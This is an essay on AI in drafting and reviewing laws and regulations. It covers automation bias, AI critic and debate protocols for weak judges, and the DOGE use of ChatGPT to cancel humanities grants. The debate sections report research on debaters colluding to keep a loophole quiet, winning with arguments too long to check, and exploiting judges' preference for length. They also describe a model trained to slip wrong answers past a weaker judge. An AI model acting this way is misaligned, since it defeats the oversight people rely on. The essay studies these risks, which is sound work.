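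Evidence on time pressure is weaker. In a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published in 2006 by a company that sells review software, reviewers who went through more than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects than average, but they may have gone faster because the code was simpler. A proper test would assign reviewers different time limits at random, and no one appears to have done this with AI-written regulations or bills.

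#### Automation bias

A tool that is usually right can make people worse at noticing when it is wrong. In a flight simulation that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) describe in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, students using an automated monitor missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce. Students without the monitor missed about 3% of the same events, even though both groups could see the instruments.

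Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in a medical trial with a chatbot. They gave six written cases, along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who received flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73.3%. Training evidently didn't stop flawed advice from harming the doctors' judgement, but the harm was limited.

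Results from studies of public officials are more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, though they could still have trusted both too much.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they didn't know about the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence.

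This may explain some of the difference between the studies, but not all of it, because the students in the flight simulation had other instruments to look at. A county lawyer checking a flagged deed has the original wording in front of her, but an official who sees only an AI summary of 50,000 comments has much less to compare it with, so she is probably more likely to accept a mistake.

### Drafting gains and review gains

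The best measurements of AI's effect on legal drafting come from experiments with law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 reduced the time students needed for four writing tasks by 12% to 32%, with the largest reduction in contract drafting.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues tested newer AI tools with 127 students. OpenAI's o1-preview raised the students' productivity, measured as quality per minute, by 34% to 140%, depending on the task. One of the largest gains came in analysing a complaint, which is closer to review than to drafting. However, the students' work contained more invented material with o1-preview than without AI.

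STARA's search was 24 to 40 times as fast as the estimate for a person, a much larger speedup than the drafting experiments found. However, those experiments timed the whole job, including any checking the students did, while STARA's 20 minutes exclude the time needed to confirm its results. The search was also an unusually favourable review task, and no comparable figure exists for deciding whether a 362-page ordinance is wise.

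Williams cites the "verification-value paradox", the argument that lawyers may spend most of the time they save by using AI on verifying its output. The student experiments are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because the students still finished sooner. But students face no sanctions for false citations and may check less than practising lawyers would.

No published study appears to measure AI's effect on both drafting and review of the same legal texts. The closest evidence comes from the software company described earlier, where output per developer doubled while the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. In a legal version, lawyers could draft bills from the same instructions with and without AI, and other lawyers could then review all the drafts, again with and without AI. Researchers would need to record the hours spent at each stage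 and count the errors left at the end. They would also need to plant some errors in the drafts, because otherwise they wouldn't know how many the reviewers had missed.

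## Using AI critics and AI debate to help a weaker judge

A flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find, so researchers in scalable oversight want AI systems to find flaws and people to confirm them. This helps only if the AI finds the flaw and the person correctly judges the AI's objection.

### Draft, objection, ruling

In the simplest version, one model writes a draft, a second model looks for faults, and a person rules on each objection. The objections have to be specific. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a model that writes a code base. A programmer may never find a subtle bug in it, but if a second model names the line and an input that makes the program fail, she only has to try that input. For a bill, the critic would name the clauses and describe a situation where they do something the sponsor doesn't want.

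Leike and his colleagues tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Some summaries were written by AI, some by people, and some by people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Readers who saw the critiques found more flaws in all three kinds, though Leike described the effect as fairly subtle. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that critiques have since helped people find bugs in AI-written code too, but that the critics also flagged problems that didn't exist.

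Some objections are as hard to check as the draft. A critic might object that a clause lets an agency spend freely, but not mention a later clause that cancels it. Leike suggests using more models to check the objections, but says it is hard to know when to trust them. Debate instead deals with the problem by letting an opponent reply.

### A dispute about one spending clause

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. The AIs, each trying only to win, both answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner.

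In a hypothetical 300-clause bill, clause 12 bars a flood agency from spending more than £5 million on a project without a committee's approval. A legislator asks two AIs whether the agency could get round this. The first says no and cites clause 12. The second says yes, because clause 140 lets the agency advance money to contractors and the bill's definitions exclude advances from spending.

The first AI replies that clause 141 makes contractors repay every advance within a year. The second points to clause 203, which lets the agency waive repayment. The first objects that clause 203 covers only advances under Part 2 of the bill, and that clause 140 is in Part 7. The second then quotes the last line of clause 140, which treats its advances as made under Part 2.

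The dispute now depends on that one line. If the first AI has no answer, the legislator can read the four clauses and the definition, confirm that they fit together, and rule that the loophole exists. If the debate had stopped one statement earlier, she would have ruled the other way. In Irving and colleagues' version, the debate therefore continues until one side gives up, even if the judge already feels sure.

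Her ruling can also be wrong if neither AI mentions a relevant clause. If clause 290 said that clause 12 applies "despite anything else in this Act", the first AI could win by quoting it. If the first AI overlooked clause 290, she would wrongly conclude that the bill had a loophole. If the second AI had overlooked clause 203, she would wrongly conclude that the bill was safe. So a win for "no" shows only that the second AI found no loophole.

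### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about idealised debates in which the judge is a fast algorithm. On its own, the judge can answer questions in P. If one AI supplies evidence, the judge can confirm "yes" answers to questions in NP. With two AIs debating for enough rounds, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, with no limit on time. Most computer scientists think this class is much larger than NP.

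Debate helps a weaker judge by giving the first AI an opponent. In a two-statement debate, let *x* be the first AI's statement and *y* the second's reply, and let *H*(*x*, *y*) mean that the judge sides with the first. The first AI can be sure of winning only if some *x* makes *H*(*x*, *y*) true for every *y*. The judge couldn't test every reply herself, but the second AI searches for one that would defeat *x*, and she has to consider only that reply.

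Their method for checking a count may require very little of the judge. Suppose one AI reports that 31,200 of 50,000 public comments oppose a rule, and a second AI disputes the figure. The first must then give a separate count for each half of the comments. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and the second AI picks a wrong one to dispute. They keep halving the disputed set, and after at most 16 rounds they disagree about a single comment, which an official reads. The official learns whether the count contains a mistake, but not whether the total is off by one or by 10,000.

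The theorem assumes perfect play, so the side with the right answer always finds the winning reply, however much computing that takes. The judge must also decide the last step correctly, and the debaters' evidence must be genuine. For human judges, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show where it holds.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, relaxes the assumption about computing. It describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the advantage even when its computing time is limited. These debates still require one side to argue for the correct answer, which Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız call a strong assumption in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026). Rewarding each AI for beating the other is supposed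 to ensure that one of them does so, but if both would rather keep a loophole quiet, the judge never hears about it.

The first experiment was far simpler than a dispute about law. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was by revealing six pixels to a judge that couldn't see the picture. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. Accuracy after a debate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program didn't have to commit to one false answer at the start.

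### Experiments with human judges

Early results with written debates depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 experiments where the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. But a 2024 study found no consistent benefit when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A legislator's position is between these two cases, because she can open the bill but may not have time to read it all.

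More recent experiments compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o cited sources for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question them.

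In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

| Study | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
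|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate beat the single adviser in both studies, but the adviser was a weak baseline because the researchers made it argue for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary AI assistant would probably be right more often. The comparison is more relevant to a legislator who hears only from a bill's sponsor. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% of the judges kept their answer.

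The gains from debate were also uneven. Among Rahman and colleagues' sceptical judges, debate's lead over the adviser was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Carro and colleagues' judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate. Their percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the final nine-point gap between the groups.

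Combining several people's verdicts may help more than a longer discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the case after reading the debate, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### When the judge is also an AI

A busy office might also let an AI rule on the objections. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

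To find the reason, Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and acted as critic, and the weaker one judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was allowed to agree with the solution, so it didn't have to invent an objection. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that counts right and wrong solutions equally. The judge improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions.

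In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Once those judges had a critic to read, they also checked the solution much less often, and they took the critic's objection as evidence and summarised it. Before adopting a critic, an office could use drafts with known faults to test for both problems. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

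One critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This may not carry over from programs to law, because a single counterexample is often enough to show that a program is wrong. The legislator in the flood agency dispute, for example, needed the replies.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A debater can also win with an argument that is too long for anyone to check. Suppose an AI defends a rule with a cost model of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may have good reason to doubt the result but be unable to identify the wrong step, and the AI that built the model may not know which it is either. The AI then wins if the judge requires its opponent to point to a specific flaw. But if she accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere", debaters can use the same reply to defeat every sound argument of that length.

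Beth Barnes, an AI researcher, identified this "obfuscated arguments" problem in 2020. In prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, one AI breaks its argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true, without having to find the false one. If the second AI considers each of 100 independent steps 99% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). The first AI then needs an argument whose conclusion remains likely despite small doubts about the steps, and some true conclusions may have no such argument.

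*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an honest debater. The checker saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different one, so the AI can't fit its second answer to the first. The method works for conclusions that would stay the same if a small share of the judgements behind them were wrong. A false conclusion of this kind needs many false judgements, so a random sample will probably catch one. In a digit-recognition test, the checker typically consulted about 76 judgements, even where the full calculation needed 67 million.

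Random checks suit some government questions far better than others. If an AI says that 62.4% of 50,000 comments oppose a rule, more than 12% of its labels must be wrong before the true share falls below half. If that many were wrong, an official who checked 40 labels at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one mistake. Random checks would be little help with the flood agency's spending limit, because the answer depends on one line in clause 140.

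### Errors that drafter and critic share

A critic trained on the same material as the drafter may have learned the same errors. Suppose a draft has ten faults and each critic catches 80% of the faults it can recognise. If the critics can recognise all ten, an average of two remain after the first critic and 0.4 after a second, independent one. If three of the faults come from an error that all the models share, the critics can't recognise those three, so an average of 4.4 remain after the first critic and about 3.3 after the second. Adding more critics of the same kind would not reduce the number below three.

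Outdated law is a likely source of shared errors. In *The Future of Facts*, researchers taught models invented facts and then trained them on new versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to verify a statement, they often accepted both the old answer and the new one. If Parliament has raised a spending limit from £5 million to £8 million, a critic might therefore confirm a draft that still says £5 million. Asking the critic what the limit is, without mentioning the draft's figure, may work better, and looking up the current statute is safer still.

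Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, then judge one another's answers. When the answering model was stronger, the judges rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of its correct ones. In some cases, including those with strong answering models, a strong judge helped hardly more than a weak one.

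All 15 models are now old, and the judges had no critic to help them. Critics improve along with drafters, so a stronger drafter doesn't necessarily win. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. They also cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, although the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

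### Judges moved by style

Finding the flaw helps little if the judge decides by how well each side argues. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people an AI debate about a short detective story and paid them a bonus for naming the culprit. Both debaters could use only facts from the story. In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical device: extra length, jargon, faulty logic, or early emphasis on a favourable fact.

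These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The researchers gave them equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the shift can't be explained by which side was right. The study was too small to show an effect for any one device. It also used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so ordinary rhetoric probably has less effect. But training a debater to win would select for persuasive devices in much the same way.

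In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the trained model learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed high. Training on the true answers, which wouldn't be available for most policy questions, reached 77.3%.

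In early runs, however, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting each critique to 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. A critic that wins by length would make a legislator reject sound bills. But the limit prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly, which could be a serious drawback when the flaw is spread over six clauses of a bill.

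### Where the courtroom comparison breaks down

Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy for AI debate. In court, experts explain technical disputes to judges and jurors who don't share their knowledge, and each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. But a lawyer has to argue for her client, while an AI debater in their game can choose its answer, even the same one as its opponent. In the experiments by Rahman, Carro and Liu and their colleagues, one debater had to argue the wrong side, so they tested a version of debate closer to a trial.

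A debater can win an AI debate by refuting a single point, which keeps the debate short. A court, by contrast, can reject one of a party's arguments and still find in its favour on the others. Irving and colleagues accept that their rule is awkward for conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence, and suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point. Most forecasts of a regulation's costs rest on evidence of this kind.

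The parties to a lawsuit may not be equally skilled. A company can pay for months of expert work that a tenants' group can't afford, and the group may lose even if it has the better argument. Two copies of one model are about equally skilled, but an AI debate about a bill would have the same weakness as the lawsuit if one side had a much better model.

Researchers can score a judge's verdict because they know who the culprit is or whether a program works. Nobody has such an answer for a disputed clause until a court rules, and the ruling partly creates the answer. If the highest court holds that an advance counts as spending, it legally does, even if the other side had the better argument. Researchers could score verdicts against decided cases, but those decisions may already be in the models' training data.

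Some disputes would remain even if both sides agreed on every fact and every clause. The two AIs could establish that a £5 million limit would delay 30 flood projects a year and prevent two corrupt ones, and legislators could still disagree about whether preventing the corrupt projects justifies the delays. Leike, who is optimistic about evaluation in general, said in his 2023 talk that he didn't know whether anyone has a good system for judging economic policy.

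Confidential evidence also makes AI debate harder to use, because agencies often rely on trade secrets or medical records. A court can seal evidence and punish a lawyer who leaks it, but in an AI debate, a dishonest debater with access to the evidence could reveal it to the judge. Chiesa and colleagues prove that giving the evidence only to the honest debater doesn't solve this in general, because the opponent and the judge may still be able to infer it from the debate. They show that a method without debate can keep the data secret if a trusted source, such as a laboratory or a physician, signs each answer that the check relies on.

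None of these experiments asked a judge to rule on a bill, a regulation or a contract. The COVID-19 claims come closest, since governments based rules on facts like those. Guan and colleagues give the example of training an AI to decide from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken, but they tested their method on digit recognition and a standard computing task. A judge of a debate about a bill would have one advantage over many of the judges in the early experiments, because she could look up any clause an AI quoted. But she wouldn't know to look for a clause that neither AI mentioned.

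## Timing, access to AI and challengers who also draft

A quick, correct check can still come too late to matter. Many official decisions take effect as soon as somebody signs them, so a checker who finds a fault must also get the decision stopped.

### Waiting for approval or acting first

A bill does nothing until legislators pass it, and a significant US regulation normally waits for OIRA review and public comment. But when an agency cancels a grant or contract, the cancellation usually stands until the agency withdraws it or a court intervenes. From 1965, some US states and counties with a history of discrimination needed federal approval before they could change their voting rules. The Supreme Court ended this requirement in practice in 2013, so their changes now take effect at once, as grant cancellations do, and stand unless someone sues and wins.

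A slow check is costly under both arrangements, but to different people. The invented figures below assume that 80% of an agency's measures are lawful and benefit the public by $1 million a month, that the other 20% are unlawful and cost the public $3 million a month, and that an unlawful measure lasts five years if nobody challenges it.

| Rule | Average loss per measure if a check takes 6 months | Average loss if it takes 18 months |
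|---|---|---|
| Measures wait for approval | $4.8 million | $14.4 million |
| Measures apply at once, and somebody challenges every unlawful one | $3.6 million | $10.8 million |
| Measures apply at once, and somebody challenges half of the unlawful ones | $19.8 million | $23.4 million |
| Measures apply at once, and a court pauses every unlawful one after a month | $0.6 million | $0.6 million |

In the first row, the loss comes from delaying lawful measures, so an agency has a reason to help the checker finish. In the other rows, the loss falls on people outside the agency, which may even benefit from a slow check. The third row is the worst because most of its loss comes from measures that nobody challenges. Getting a larger share of unlawful measures challenged would therefore help more than speeding up the courts.

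### How DOGE cancelled the humanities grants

At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, outside experts and staff assess each grant application. The law then normally requires the agency's chair to wait for advice from a council of private citizens before approving or rejecting the application. It doesn't require this advice before the agency cancels a grant.

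In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon 2026), a federal court in New York described how DOGE employees cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two of the employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met the agency's leaders on 12 March 2025. The agency's staff had already rated its grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects. Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "N/A" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters, and he didn't define DEI. DOGE made most of the cancellations on 2 April, three weeks after the first meeting.

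Many of the answers were obviously poor. ChatGPT linked the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI because the project celebrated historic architecture and culture. The spreadsheet of answers has 1,162 rows, so at a minute each, a person could have read them all in about 19 hours.

The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, noticed the problem in time. On 1 April he emailed Fox that funding should continue wherever the stated reason showed no DEI component. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, but he could see that some of them made no sense. Although the law gave him authority over the grants, he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and in practice he couldn't stop the cancellations.

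### Four hundred days to a ruling

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2025 | DOGE carries out most of the cancellations | |
| 1 May 2025 | Three scholarly associations file the first lawsuit | 29 |
| 18 December 2025 | The court finds the government's record incomplete and orders it to produce more | 231 |
| 6 March 2026 | The associations ask for judgment without a trial | 78 |
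| 7 May 2026 | The court rules against the government | 62 |

The March date comes from the American Historical Association's *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit*. AI could have shortened some of the work in these 400 days, such as sorting documents and writing briefs. But much of the time was spent arguing about what the government had to disclose and then getting it, and AI couldn't have analysed documents before the government handed them over.

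Later in 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon granted interim relief, suspending the cancellations and barring the government from committing the money to anything else. This protected the funds but didn't get them to the scholars. She wrote in her final ruling that the cancellations were still in effect that day and that neither order required immediate payment. The plaintiffs called the decision a "complete victory", but the Authors Guild said it would watch to make sure the government restored every grant, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*.

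For several plaintiffs, the ruling came after the time they had set aside for the work. McMahon gives full grant periods for five of the individual scholars and writers, and four of those periods had ended before she ruled. One of them, Elizabeth Kadetsky, had a grant to write a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She says the agency required her to take a year's leave from her university job to write it. The leave was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

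The federal appeals court for New York is still considering whether the cancellations violated the constitutional right to equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

An agency can also end a case by withdrawing its action. A district judge blocked a White House budget office memo that paused a wide range of federal grants and loans. The office then rescinded the memo, and an appeals court later lifted the block because there was nothing left to decide, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. The challengers therefore lost the order that would have protected them.

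### What the ChatGPT record added

The government first gave the court 27 documents, and none of them mentioned AI or keyword searches. After the December order, it produced about 3,700 more. The new documents showed Fox's ChatGPT prompts, the responses and how DOGE had used those responses.

Hundreds of the reasons ChatGPT gave for counting grants as DEI referred only to a race, a gender or another protected trait. One grant counted as DEI because "[t]he book explores a Black-led project." These reasons helped to show that the government had classified grants by race. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher 2026) calls such direct evidence of discriminatory intent extremely rare in constitutional cases. The government argued that the classifications were ChatGPT's, not its own, but McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.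 Fox couldn't name a case in which he had disagreed with ChatGPT and kept a grant.

The plaintiffs might well have won without the prompts. In 2025, before she knew about ChatGPT, McMahon had found that their free-speech claim was likely to succeed. She also had Fox's own list of search terms, which included "Tribal" and "Gay", and his testimony that he agreed with ChatGPT's answers. Her finding that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants rested mainly on emails and testimony about who had made the decisions. The new evidence made the most difference to this claim, because in 2025 she had thought the plaintiffs hadn't shown it was likely to succeed.

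A prompt can be better evidence than an official's private thoughts, because it records the test the official applied. But if Fox had asked for a budget reason to cancel each grant, the answers would have revealed much less about his motive, and the next official may be more careful. Challengers also need access to the prompts, and these plaintiffs got beyond the agency's own record only because the judge found it badly incomplete.

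### The case that overseers will fall behind

The NEH cancellations support a wider worry that governments and companies using AI will act faster than courts, legislatures and the press can respond. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI will strengthen presidents by letting them direct the executive branch more closely. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider an extreme case in which a leader has exclusive access to the most capable systems.

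Aubrey Wilson is a former House committee staffer who now works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff to use AI. In her 2026 *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, she told House appropriators that Congress is innovating so slowly that it faces a shortfall it "will never overcome".

The argument has four parts:

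- **Access.** Congressional staff told Wilson that they felt behind and didn't know what the rules allowed, and the House's own legislative drafters can't use commercial AI at all. Training hosted by the House began only in February 2026.
- **Procurement.** The House puts every new tool through the same security assessment, whatever the risk. Approval can take more than a year, and some requests never get a formal answer. If a tool improves every four months, a version approved after a year is three updates old.
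- **Budgets.** The House's AI Center of Excellence has had no dedicated staff or money. Wilson says the agencies that support Congress lack the innovation offices that executive agencies have. Newspapers and small advocacy groups usually have less money still.
- **Procedure.** An official can send 1,400 termination letters in a few days, but a court has to hear both sides, and a legislature has to assemble a majority. Better software does little to shorten either process.

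Overseers may also fall behind because they hold AI to a higher standard. Wilson reports that the head of the Library of Congress wanted $5.4 million for an AI platform but said its research service couldn't risk a single invented citation. She argues that no AI system can always be right, so this standard leaves expensive tools unused. DOGE, by contrast, accepted ChatGPT's one-line reasons with hardly any review. A research service's mistakes damage its own credibility, while DOGE's mistakes harmed the scholars. Those whose errors mainly harm other people will tend to adopt AI first.

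Wilson has an interest in the outcome, because her foundation designed the new House technology office that she wants Congress to fund. She also doesn't measure how much faster executive agencies have become. But her requests total only $2.15 million, including $50,000 for the legislative drafters to test AI tools. If she is right about what the money would do, the gap in access would be cheap to narrow, but the procedural gap would remain.

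Courts already have more access to AI than this argument implies. Williams cites a survey in which more than 60% of 112 federal judges reported using at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% used AI for legal research. New York's court system, however, considers general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing under its policy for judges and staff.

### Lawsuits that people write with chatbots

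The best evidence against the outpacing argument is that overseers and challengers also write documents, and AI makes that easier too. A tenant or a reporter can use a chatbot the day it comes out, without a security review. The most complete measurements come from lawsuits.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. People without lawyers had brought about 11% of these cases for years, but brought 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. If the number of cases with lawyers stayed the same, self-represented cases rose by 63% but total cases rose by only 7%.

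The increase appeared in types of case that mostly need formulaic documents, such as credit disputes and foreclosures, but not in complex ones, such as patent suits. One would expect this pattern if chatbots were helping, but other changes could also have affected the simple cases more. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* urges a closer look at the study, which is still a working draft.

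Shah and Levy also looked for AI text in the complaints themselves. They randomly selected 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. In this sample, mentioned earlier, flagged text rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If the 2026 figure is a share of complaints, its margin of error is about five percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain the rise.

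Pangram, which Atkinson and O'Bryan also used, can't show whether a chatbot built the legal claim or only tidied up someone's own account. It will also miss a complaint that a person wrote after asking a chatbot which law to cite.

*The New Pro Se* reports a similar result from a different method, comparing the writing style of recent complaints with that of complaints from before generative AI. In civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory", AI accounted for an estimated 13.9% of recent complaints that self-represented people wrote without a standard form. Many of these people appeared to be suing for the first time.

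Their complaints cited more authorities but were no more likely to win. Courts dismissed them more often, and the cases ended at earlier stages. These results don't prove that AI made the complaints worse, because AI may have helped people file cases that a lawyer would have advised against. One observer of employment lawsuits told Bloomberg Government that pleadings had improved. But *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* also counts more than a dozen recent cases in which judges warned or punished plaintiffs over fake or misstated precedents.

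#### What this does to the courts

Most of these lawsuits have nothing to do with AI-written regulations or cancelled grants, but they affect how quickly courts can review such actions because the same judges hear both kinds of case. Shah and Levy describe the self-represented cases as "heavier", according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. If each one also takes more work, the courts' workload has grown by more than the number of cases.

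Suppose AI brings a court 100 extra complaints, ten of them are valid, and each takes three hours to screen. The court spends 300 hours finding ten valid claims that it would otherwise never have seen. That could be an excellent use of its time, but it leaves less time for other cases. If the screening delays a ruling on an agency's mass cancellation by two months, the agency benefits from complaints against somebody else.

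### Comments, information requests and questions

Agencies faced mass-produced comments before ChatGPT existed. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many were copies or slight variations of a few templates, so an agency could answer them in groups.

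A challenger could use AI to draft 200 comments on a proposed rule, each raising a different, specific objection. If each objection is significant enough to need an answer and each answer takes three hours, the agency faces 600 hours of work, while the challenger has spent perhaps a day drafting. Ascher suggests that agencies use language models as devil's advocates, but a trade association opposed to the rule can also use them to find objections. The agency can use AI to draft its answers too, though officials would then have to check them.

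Information requests impose a similar burden. Writing one takes minutes, while an official may need days to search the files and remove confidential material. US agencies are supposed to reply within 20 working days but often take much longer. If AI leads to many more requests, a journalist with an important one may wait longer still. Being able to write a request quickly also doesn't guarantee full disclosure. Even in the NEH lawsuit, the government disclosed the ChatGPT material only after a judge intervened.

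Parliamentary questions create work for ministers' staff in the same way, but there seems to be no published count of how many are written with AI's help. The closest evidence is the Swedish motions that Suvanto and colleagues flagged, which suggest that at least some legislators use AI to produce formal proposals, regardless of what their parliaments' official tools allow.

### Binding the executive with more detailed laws

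Legislators could also use AI to give the executive less room to act in the first place, as Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025). Legislators have few staff and little time, so they often leave the details of a law to an agency or take them from a lobbyist. AI could help them write the details themselves. A more detailed law gives the agency less discretion, which shifts power from the executive to the legislature.

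The NEH case gives this argument some support. Congress had specified by statute who decides on grants, whose advice that person needs and what happens if a recipient fails to do the work. McMahon could compare DOGE's conduct with that text and conclude that DOGE had no authority. If the statute had only told the president to support the humanities, she would have had much less to compare that conduct with.

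But the details didn't prevent the cancellations. A detailed law makes a violation easier to prove, but somebody still has to sue and wait. A longer law is also harder to check for hidden provisions. If lobbyists use the same tools to supply the details, the legislature may gain less power than claimed.

The type of detail matters more than the amount. One sentence preventing any cancellation from taking effect before the council had reviewed it would probably have helped the scholars more than 50 pages on what counts as a suitable project. Legislators can write such a sentence without AI, but they have to think of it. A model could help by searching a bill for powers that an official can use immediately and alone.

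### Who gains under which rule

US procurement law has a rule that falls between approval in advance and a lawsuit afterwards. If a losing bidder protests to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) soon enough, the agency normally has to put the contract on hold for up to 100 days while the GAO decides. The bidder doesn't first have to persuade a judge to intervene, though the agency can override the hold in urgent cases.

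| Default rule | If only the proposer uses AI | If challengers use it too |
|---|---|---|
| The action waits for approval | The proposer gains little, unless tired reviewers approve drafts they haven't read properly | Opponents of change gain, because officials must answer more objections |
| The action stands until a court stops it | The proposer gains, because each action lasts as long as its lawsuit | People who couldn't afford a lawyer gain, if courts can pick out the strong claims |
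| A challenge pauses the action | The proposer gains only when nobody objects in time | Every challenger gains, including one with a weak case who profits from delay |

The outpacing argument is most convincing for the middle row, which includes the NEH cancellations. It is weakest for the top row, because an executive that needs approval can't get far ahead of the people who give it. Many of the drafts discussed earlier, including bills and most major regulations, are in the top row. A government that wants to benefit from AI's speed therefore has a reason to act through orders, cancellations and contracts instead.

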